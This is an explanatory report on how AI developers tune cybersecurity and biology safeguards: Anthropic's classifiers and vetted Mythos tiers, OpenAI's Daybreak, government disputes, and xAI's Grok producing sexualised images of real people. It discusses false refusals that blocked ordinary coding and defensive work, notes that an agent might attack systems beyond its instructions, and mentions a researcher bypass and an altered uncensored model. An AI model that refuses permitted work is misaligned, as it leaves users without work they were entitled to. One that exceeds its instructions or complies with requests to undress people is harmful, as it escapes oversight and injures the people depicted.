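The September change included a clear policy change. In July, Anthropic had published four categories of cybersecurity work. Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. They also blocked a large fraction of low-risk dual-use work as a safety margin. Anthropic meant to allow harmless work, which included debugging and fixing known flaws, but accepted that the safety margin would block some of it.

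Under those rules, a search for vulnerabilities could be high-risk or low-risk. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. It was less worried about flaws that existing tools could find, although the margin caught many of those searches too.

Fable 5.1 uses a different test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that general users may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the form in which computers run it. Defenders usually have the source code for their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. As written, the rule no longer depends on how hard a flaw is to find. General users can now run some searches that Anthropic had classed as high-risk two months earlier, as well as low-risk ones that the safety margin had blocked.

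The new permission also covers much of what caused the June suspension. Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to make Fable 5 find vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, any customer could ask it to find them in source code, though exploits were still prohibited. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases, so officials probably knew about this change, which suggests that the government's position had softened too.

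Better recognition accounts for another part of the 60% drop. Anthropic took real cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 had. It still blocked more than Opus 5 because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is more capable of carrying out attacks.

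There is little sign that Anthropic accepted more misses in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the examples that the company's rules define as harmful, which is better evidence than it published for biology. But a test on which the classifiers score close to the maximum can't reveal a small decline, and the newly permitted searches no longer count as harmful, so allowing them doesn't count as a miss.

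Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts more emphasis on price and performance. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than before, and generates text up to 30% faster. Anthropic still describes the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong and directs professionals in those fields to its expanded verification programmes.

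### Did rivals gain?

OpenAI was the obvious company to benefit, but its new model was also delayed. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, and a limited preview for trusted partners did not begin until 26 June. Customers who lost Fable 5 could use GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older models, which the export controls did not cover.

Once GPT-5.6 was generally available, testers disagreed about which model was better. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that some considered Fable more intelligent and GPT-5.6 more reliable for everyday tasks. The investor Matt Shumer found Fable "quite a bit better" on almost everything he tried. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, recommended GPT-5.6 for everyday tasks and Fable for far more ambitious ones. None of the testers Axios quotes mentions refusals. Fewer interruptions may have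 contributed to GPT-5.6's reputation for reliability, but so may speed or consistency.

GPT-5.6 was also a poor alternative for people tired of security filters, because OpenAI had made its own cybersecurity safeguards much stricter. People who wanted far fewer refusals needed another provider, such as Abliteration.ai, which offered an altered model.

Fable's quality probably helped Anthropic keep customers. According to the Center for AI Safety, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance work. That was about twice the share of the next-best model, Opus 4.8. Customers had no equally capable alternative at launch, so many would have tolerated some false refusals. But falling back to Opus 4.8 on a difficult project could roughly halve the chance of finishing it.

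A benchmark that Anthropic published with Fable 5.1 gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity filters that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and Anthropic says that interventions probably lowered Fable's scores. Fable 5.1 still finished 18.5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3%. This is a single test, run by Anthropic, and it measures coding and not biology. But it suggests that a developer with a large lead in quality can tolerate more false positives than one whose rivals are level with it.

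Customers also had reasons other than refusals to leave Fable 5. At launch, it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks and charge for it separately. After the suspension, businesses also knew that the model could suddenly become unavailable. An ordinary drop in Fable's usage over the summer would not show which reason mattered most.

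Some business customers were more concerned about privacy. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and answers so that it could investigate jailbreaks and misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because that would have exposed its secret questions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that the policy could also let governments access customers' data. This safety measure therefore has a commercial cost that refusal counts don't include.

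With Fable 5.1, Anthropic responded to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. It estimated that typical workloads would cost 25% less, and it let eligible businesses use the model without having their data retained. It had developed a new privacy system with more than 100 customers. Because these changes came at the same time, it is impossible to tell how much of any later growth came from fewer refusals.

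Customers put off by Fable's restrictions could also switch to another Anthropic model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Its cybersecurity safeguards also triggered less often. By selling both models, Anthropic kept some of the customers who left Fable. When a blocked request fell back to an Opus model, it also stayed on Anthropic's servers. A company with only one strong model would have had more to lose by restricting it.

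Anthropic may have had little spare capacity to sell. It expected very high demand for Fable 5 and restricted subscribers' access until it had enough computing power. When the model returned in July, subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and only for the first week. A company that cannot serve everyone who wants its product loses less by refusing some requests.

The restrictions did not stop Anthropic from going public. Goldman reports that the company had filed confidentially for an initial public offering just over a week before the Fable 5 launch. It went public in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Investors evidently did not think that strict safeguards had ruined the business, but they were valuing the whole company, including coding products that the biology restrictions barely affected. The offering therefore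 does not show whether false positives slowed Anthropic's growth.

Any losses were probably greatest among professional biologists and security testers. On a help page covering Fable 5.1, Anthropic still advised against using the model for professional biology research or drug development and told cybersecurity users to expect frequent fallbacks. Some of these users may have moved to Opus or applied for vetted access, and others may have switched to a rival, but no published figures show how many did.

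## Can fewer restrictions be sold only to vetted buyers?

Biologists and security testers had the most reason to leave Fable 5, but they are easier to identify than most customers because many have employers, certifications or published work that a company can check. A developer can therefore offer these professionals a more permissive model than it offers the public. Economists call this market segmentation. It works only if the seller can tell the groups of buyers apart and stop one group from passing its version of the product to the other.

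Anthropic now charges vetted buyers nothing extra for permissiveness, although companies usually segment a market to charge some buyers more. In April 2026 it priced its first Mythos model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for the current version, the same as for Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model. Vetted customers must prove who they are and secure their accounts, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default. Anthropic benefits by keeping customers who might otherwise go to a seller with fewer checks.

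### How restricted release spread

Anthropic launched its first large access scheme on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos Preview was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so the company would not release it generally. Anthropic gave the model to large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. A second document titled *Project Glasswing*, which summarises the model's system card, notes that classifiers monitored these users for misuse but did not block their requests.

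In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Sam Altman publicly criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos to selected users, then similarly restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that on 30 April Altman announced a release of the model "to critical cyber defenders". Applicants had to submit their credentials and say how they planned to use it.

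Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to match Mythos, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 already beat it on a range of hacking exercises. A general release of GPT-5.5-Cyber would so have appealed to everyone Anthropic had turned away, but OpenAI evidently thought the risks outweighed those sales. Those risks may have included lawsuits and government intervention as well as misuse.

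Restricting access can also be profitable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and notes that selective access lets both companies earn money from hacking abilities they don't want to release widely. Security firms fear falling behind competitors that have the best models. A developer that sells only to vetted buyers therefore gives up less revenue than it might seem.

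### What OpenAI's vetted customers get

On 10 August 2026 OpenAI divided access to Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends the Daybreak Blue tier for most defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen security requests on the standard service, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red gives people who develop exploits or do penetration testing access to models trained specially for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

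To show the difference, OpenAI wrote an internal test of advanced security requests, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login, and counted how often each model completed them.

| Model | Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard service | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

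Removing the filters let through only one more request in every 200, so almost all the refusals on this test come from the model's own training. OpenAI had to train a different model to remove them. Daybreak Blue may still be very useful, because OpenAI designed the test around work meant for Daybreak Red. OpenAI gives no completion rates for the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant to support, where the filters probably cause more of the refusals.

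Like Abliteration.ai, OpenAI is advertising how rarely its model refuses. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* calls the refusal rate the number that matters in the announcement. Researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber had complained of persistent refusals. Vetting did not end the competition to refuse less, because customers who had passed the checks still expected the model to do what they asked.

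The completion rate measures willingness, and a model can complete a request badly. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up, a result OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test with a standard step limit. A customer who moves from Blue to Red is mostly buying fewer refusals, along with better skills for some tasks.

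The test also doesn't show whether GPT-5.6-Cyber can tell a professional from a criminal. The sample request that OpenAI published doesn't include who is asking or whether the system's owner has agreed. A professional and a criminal could send the same request, so OpenAI has to tell them apart when it approves the account. It checks identity, monitors use, limits customers to approved purposes and requires legal declarations. Since September it has also required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key.

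Besides vetting buyers, OpenAI assesses a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing it. It released GPT-5.6-Cyber after judging that the model's hacking abilities were "High" but not "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Three days earlier, it had delayed another model, Astra, because it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI has since developed GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2.

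### What Anthropic unlocks

Anthropic takes a different technical approach, in which Mythos differs from Fable only in its safeguards. This lets the company unlock security work without unlocking biology. Its Cyber Verification Program originally offered one level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this with three tiers, all including Mythos, and moved Glasswing members into the highest. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with those for its life-sciences scheme and for Daybreak.

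| Access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Proof of identity, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, stricter account security |
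| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life-science professionals | Mythos for professional research and development | Vetting, in a scheme developed with the US government |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-5.6 Sol without its security filters | Identity checks, monitoring, legal declarations |
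| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations | Models trained to refuse less | The same, for work that includes advanced research or testing |

Anthropic prohibits all vetted customers, even those in its highest tier, from destroying data on a large scale, knocking services offline, causing physical damage, extorting money or interfering in elections. It also warns them that the classifiers may still block some work their tier allows. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the ordinary biology safeguards still apply to security testers in every tier.

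Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the safeguards on professional biology and leaves the rest in place. When Anthropic announced it in September, it had enrolled only the first participants, with the US government's help. By November, life scientists in general could apply. OpenAI has a similar scheme for trusted access in the life sciences. Its terms restrict customers to research that their institution has authorised and that their approved applications describe, such as vaccine development or clinical work.

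### Does vetting relieve pressure on the public model?

The case for vetting is that the strongest complaints about refusals come from a small number of professionals. If they can get a permissive version, the developer can keep the public one strict without losing them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Defenders are also organised. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, around 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk. They were objecting to a government ban, but they could protest just as publicly against a company's filters.

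OpenAI's test results fit this argument. The company raised its vetted model's completion rate to 95% while leaving the public model at 1.5%. Without Daybreak, it would have had to refuse nearly all these requests from professionals or answer many more of them from everyone.

Anthropic's experience fits less well. It loosened Fable's public cybersecurity rules on 1 September, before it opened the Mythos tiers. Security teams could already apply for looser versions of its Opus and Sonnet models. SecurityWeek reported in July that Opus 5's ordinary safeguards were also lighter than Fable 5's and were expected to intervene 85% less often, and that verified customers could get them loosened further. If offering looser models to vetted professionals had been enough, Anthropic would have had less reason to change the public model. But those professionals could get looser versions only of weaker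 models, so the summer's events don't fairly test whether vetted access is enough.

The months since October provide better evidence, though they are few. Anthropic has let security teams apply for Mythos, and when it released Fable 5.2 in November, it announced no new permissions for the public. Vetting may have reduced the pressure, or the September changes may equally have already dealt with most complaints.

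Vetting can't do much for customers who don't intend to do security work. A programmer whose debugging session trips a filter is unlikely to apply to a cybersecurity programme, and Anthropic tells such people they don't need to. A more accurate classifier would help them more. But in Anthropic's own test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the public safeguards lowered the score by less than one percentage point. If that gap is typical, most customers would gain very little from vetted access.

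Anthropic could not examine every potential buyer as closely as it examined Apple or JPMorganChase, because there would be too many. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. Serving them would mean expanding access about a thousandfold.

### Who gets left out?

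Access schemes favour large organisations that can document their work. An independent researcher can get Anthropic's Defense Access by showing government identification and, if asked, taking a live selfie, but cannot get Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a public record of finding flaws needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Many competent newcomers would not meet these requirements, and they are also the people most likely to try an uncensored model, because it costs little and requires no certificates.

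Nationality can also be a barrier. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only certain US organisations could use it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from October, says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the capabilities or compel the applicant to share access. These concerns are reasonable, but screening for them may exclude defenders in countries where attacks are common and security staff are scarce.

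People without access may also miss warnings about the flaws that members find. Glasswing's original terms restricted what members could share, because partners feared that attackers would target them. According to Quartz, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic in May 2026 that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic then said members could share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media if they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure. The change helps small organisations fix known flaws, but they still have to wait for somebody else to find them.

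Developers can reach some of these users by selling a permissive model's results rather than the model itself. Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a company's code and suggesting fixes, now runs on Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes work with security companies to build the model into their products, and $35 million in credits for open-source security. A customer who receives a list of flaws and suggested patches doesn't need to instruct the model, which leaves much less room for misuse.

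### Checks that fail and access that leaks

A provider can verify who its customers are and what work they have done, but not what they will do next. Anthropic therefore looks for misuse in the data it retains, and it may withdraw access at any time. Some of its requirements also rely on an organisation's own declaration, so a dishonest applicant could lie. Anyone Anthropic rejects may apply again after seven days.

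Stolen accounts may be a bigger problem than dishonest customers. A criminal who takes over a tester's account gets the permissive model along with the tester's good record, which is why both companies put so much effort into login security. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived API keys, the codes programs use to reach the model, even in its lowest tier. Even so, if 200,000 organisations had vetted access and one in a thousand misused it or lost control of an account, 200 permissive accounts would be in the wrong hands.

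Vetting customers also doesn't stop an AI agent from going beyond its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. An honest tester could tell an agent to test one system, and the agent could attack another. OpenAI advises customers to run such agents in isolated environments and encourages them to use a mode that reviews risky actions before they happen. These precautions depend partly on the customer, who may skip them when in a hurry.

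Vetted customers could also resell their access, and the two companies handle this risk differently. Anthropic's customers need separate approval to use vetted access for clients. In an approved managed service, the customer's staff run the model and give clients only finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that clients can use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. It has not yet opened applications for products in which clients can prompt the model. It may expel anyone who serves clients without permission. OpenAI lets companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build Daybreak models into security products and services. This spreads the benefits faster, but OpenAI must trust its partners to control who uses those products.

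### Do developers compete to vet less?

If two companies offer equally capable models, a professional will probably choose the one with the shorter application form, so the company with weaker checks gains customers. A criminal also only has to pass those weaker checks to get the same capability, which makes the other company's careful vetting much less protective.

There are some signs of this competition. OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Red, while Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations. In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days and was not yet reviewing client-facing products. It now aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and accepts applications for some client-facing products. Red Team Access still has a two-week target, and demand has pushed reviews beyond it.

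Faster approval does not have to mean weaker checks, since a company can hire reviewers or automate the simple cases. Both developers have also made their account security stricter, which they would be unlikely to do if they were competing only on convenience. So far they seem to compete on approval speed, on the range of work they allow and, in OpenAI's case, on how rarely the vetted model refuses. Neither company publishes how many dishonest applicants it catches, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if vetting got worse.

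### The government as gatekeeper and customer

The US government influences this market partly by deciding who may buy. It reviews applicants for Anthropic's highest tier and approved the 20 or so partners that received GPT-5.6 Sol first. Its decisions can also favour one competitor. On 22 June, while export controls were keeping Anthropic's newest models off the market, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and announced more partnerships abroad. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Neither OpenAI nor the White House explained the difference in treatment. A cautious company can still lose sales if officials restrict it but not an equally capable rival.

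The government is also a very large customer, and it has objected to Anthropic's limits on use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to defence systems.

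This dispute is about what written policy allows a known customer to do, so verifying the Pentagon's identity or improving classifiers would not have settled it. An ordinary company that dislikes a provider's policy can switch providers. The Pentagon could also penalise the provider, and a rival willing to accept the Pentagon's terms could take over the work.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government may designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August against a parallel designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, which was made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked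 the full appeals court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the appeals ruling stood.

The appeals court's reasoning could undermine vetted access in general. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But a developer needs that ability to monitor vetted customers, update safeguards and cut off those who misuse the model. If defence buyers come to regard such control as a defect, they will favour suppliers that give it up, or open-weight models they can run themselves.

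Anthropic has some leverage too, because the military has wanted its best model. Babu reported for Reuters in May 2026 that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and fix flaws across the US government while rushing to finish moving away from Anthropic. That leverage shrinks as rivals catch up, and OpenAI's security models were already close. Anthropic is also wary of indirect military work. Under its October rules, it is more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it considers them more likely to pass on or repurpose what they get.

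## What does permissiveness cost the company that sells it?

Vetted access lets a developer relax its rules for a few customers it has checked, whereas Elon Musk's company xAI relaxed its rules for everyone. In December 2025 it added the image-editing tools of its chatbot, Grok, to Musk's social network X. Within weeks users were making thousands of sexualised pictures an hour, including some of real women and, apparently, of children. Regulators opened investigations, state governments sued, and xAI withdrew part of the feature. But Grok's downloads jumped during the scandal, and in early December 2026 the European Commission still had not decided its case.

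### From rude jokes to sexual images

Musk founded xAI in 2023, several years behind its main rivals, and needed a way to make Grok stand out. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes how he promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, in contrast to rivals he called "woke". Grok launched as an edgy and occasionally vulgar chatbot, and in 2025 xAI extended this image to sex.

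After leaving his government post that May, Musk spent much of his time at xAI's offices trying to make Grok more popular. He promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. The company released Ani, an anime-style companion it instructed to be extremely jealous and "a little horny". It instructed another companion to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now".

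xAI also changed what it taught the model. It had originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. By summer 2025 a person working on the image generator heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. That person often saw requests to undress someone and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

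For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three members, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Safety staff at X warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. X's filters helped little because they detected child sexual abuse material by comparing pictures with a database of known images, which would not include a newly edited photograph.

Siddiqui and colleagues base this account on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees, some of them anonymous. The documents are good evidence that xAI chose to work with sexual content and designed its companions to hold people's attention. The claim that it loosened safeguards to win users depends more on the interviews, though the new measure of success fits it well. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, says most companies once avoided realistic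 images of real people but are now loosening those limits as they try to show that they have growing audiences and products people will pay for.

### How many images did Grok make?

The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, or roughly 11,400 an hour. About 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. Briefly's *How Elon Musk Turned Grok Into a Pedo Chatbot* repeats another researcher's estimate of more than 6,600 an hour. Both figures could be right if the researchers looked at different days or defined "sexualised" differently.

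These are estimates of what the pictures looked like. Not all were nudes, and many showed women in bikinis or suggestive poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes at least 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, which is more definite than the Centre's wording. A sexualised picture of someone who looks like a child may not meet a given country's legal definition, and the apparent age may be wrong.

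Users mostly got Grok to edit photographs on X by replying to them with a short request. Musk said he knew of no naked underage images and that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, though "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make it do something unexpected. Such hacking would mean that Grok had the right rules but wasn't robust enough. A model that complies with open requests has its refusal threshold in the wrong place, which a company can discover by trying a few requests before launch.

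### Did the images bring users?

Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to the market-intelligence firm Sensor Tower. The app rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's chart of free apps into the top ten. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, but he did not mention the images.

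It is hard to tell how much of the growth came from permissiveness. The scandal was widely reported, and some people probably downloaded Grok out of curiosity. Musk was also promoting a new model at the time. People could edit photographs on X without downloading the Grok app, so the download figures may miss many of the people the feature attracted.

The figures also don't show whether the newcomers stayed. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for the last quarter of 2025, mostly before the scandal, but there is no comparable figure for later in 2026. We can't tell from Zou's June survey whether January's users had left, because there is no earlier survey to compare it with. But so few Americans in that survey relied mainly on Grok that not many American newcomers can have made it their main assistant.

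xAI did try to earn money from the demand. During the scandal it stopped Grok from generating images in replies on X for people without a paid subscription, although 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* describes the paywall as leaky. As The Nation (2026) points out, X was now selling the tool as part of an $8 monthly subscription, which one British activist called "the monetization of abuse". A paywall does reduce misuse, because it puts off casual users and leaves a payment record. It also gives the company a direct financial interest in the people who remain.

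### What xAI gave up

Later in January, X went further, saying in a statement quoted in a PBS broadcast that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also promised to block the creation of such images wherever they are illegal, and said xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make such images in the app afterwards. xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building systems that detect abuse.

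Musk kept a looser rule for invented people, saying that American users with adult settings switched on could still generate "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. So xAI restricted the images that hurt identifiable people and kept much of the rest of its permissive brand, including the political openness that put it at the top of SpeechMap's ranking. Permissiveness on those subjects has hurt xAI far less, since images of invented people depict nobody who could sue. Business customers who want inoffensive output may also have avoided Grok, but nobody has published figures on how many did.

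### Investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time. The Commission is using the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X or closely enough connected to it.

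Grok's main commercial advantage is its connection to X, which put the image tool in front of everyone with an account. That connection is also why this law applies, and it exposed X to duties that a separate image site with few visitors would not have.

The law has worked slowly, however. The Commission opened its case in early 2026, and on 3 December Vergnolle described it as unresolved. By comparison, US export controls stopped sales of Fable 5 three days after its launch. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for other breaches, such as misleading blue checkmarks, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The US Justice Department is supporting X's court challenge to that fine, and American officials are pressing Europe to enforce the law less strictly. A company with powerful political allies may therefore face lighter penalties than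 others would for the same conduct.

In the United States, the pressure has come from lawsuits. PBS reported that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, accused the company of negligence over explicit deepfakes of her. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

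Jones is using xAI's marketing as evidence against it. A developer that advertised its lack of a filter will find it harder to argue that it tried to prevent harm than one whose filter failed. Any seller that promises AI that never refuses could face the same problem. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims. SpaceXSI, as Musk's AI business is now called, says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. The states are also suing its parent company, SpaceX, which can afford to pay damages if a court orders them.

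### Whom does each brake reach?

Several other laws and private companies can raise the cost of selling permissiveness. Each works on some sellers and barely affects others.

| Brake | Whom it reaches | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Users who make illegal images, and sometimes a company's managers | Anonymous users, and operators abroad |
| Negligence and consumer-protection suits | Companies with a known address and money | Sellers with few assets |
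| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms, app stores and search engines | Small sites |
| EU nudification ban | Any provider that offers such a system in the EU | Operators that authorities can't find or fine |
| App stores | Makers of phone apps | Websites and downloadable models |
| Payment companies | Services that charge by card | Free services, and those that take cryptocurrency |

French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to increase X's value, according to a Le Monde report from March that Vergnolle cites. If the suspicion is correct, publicity was a motive for the scandal as well as a result of it.

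### The EU ban on nudification

On 2 December 2026 the EU began prohibiting AI systems that digitally undress people. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) explains that the rule covers realistic images, video or other media that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, nobody may sell, deploy or use such systems in the EU. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and victims can go to court themselves.

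The ban extends beyond sites that advertise undressing. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against these images, such as a system that detects abuse. A provider could therefore break the law by offering a general-purpose image generator whose filters are too weak. A company that refuses to generate these images no longer has to worry about losing European customers to a law-abiding rival that agrees to.

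Smaller, less visible operators have not obeyed it so far. On the first day, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Most seemed to rely on a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that the person in the photograph has consented.

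Mantzarlis also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites, to avoid exposing anyone real. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six produced a nude image for free. The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the person didn't exist. But a site that accepts such a picture probably can't recognise a real person who hasn't consented. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either access to the sites' internal processes or legal permission to test them with photographs that volunteers have donated.

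One day is too short to judge the ban, but NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only site that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law, which gave it an obvious legal connection to an EU country. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, but an authority still has to find an offshore operator and collect the fine. Even perfect enforcement in Europe would leave most of the business untouched, because only about a sixth of the visits came from there.

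### App stores, payments and hosting

Authorities that can't reach an anonymous site may be able to reach the companies it depends on. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. An app store can remove a product from millions of phones far faster than a court can, but it may choose not to. Apple evidently kept Grok in its store in January, because the app rose through Apple's chart while the scandal was at its height. Apple loses almost nothing by dropping an obscure undressing app, but dropping Grok would have meant a fight with Musk and complaints from many users.

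Mantzarlis found that nudification sites also relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta. *Targeted and Ignored*, an October policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), recommends that the EU require app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars to check whom they serve. It also suggests British-style liability for companies that fail to prevent an offence.

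Payment companies could do a lot of damage to a site that depends on subscriptions. They would do less to stop individual acts of abuse in the short term, since six of the ten sites in Mantzarlis's test gave away a nude image. Over time, a site without income would struggle to pay for its computers, unless its customers were willing to use cryptocurrency. Card companies can also drop a business without proving any offence, so lawful sellers of erotic fiction or adult role-play may lose their accounts along with the abusers.

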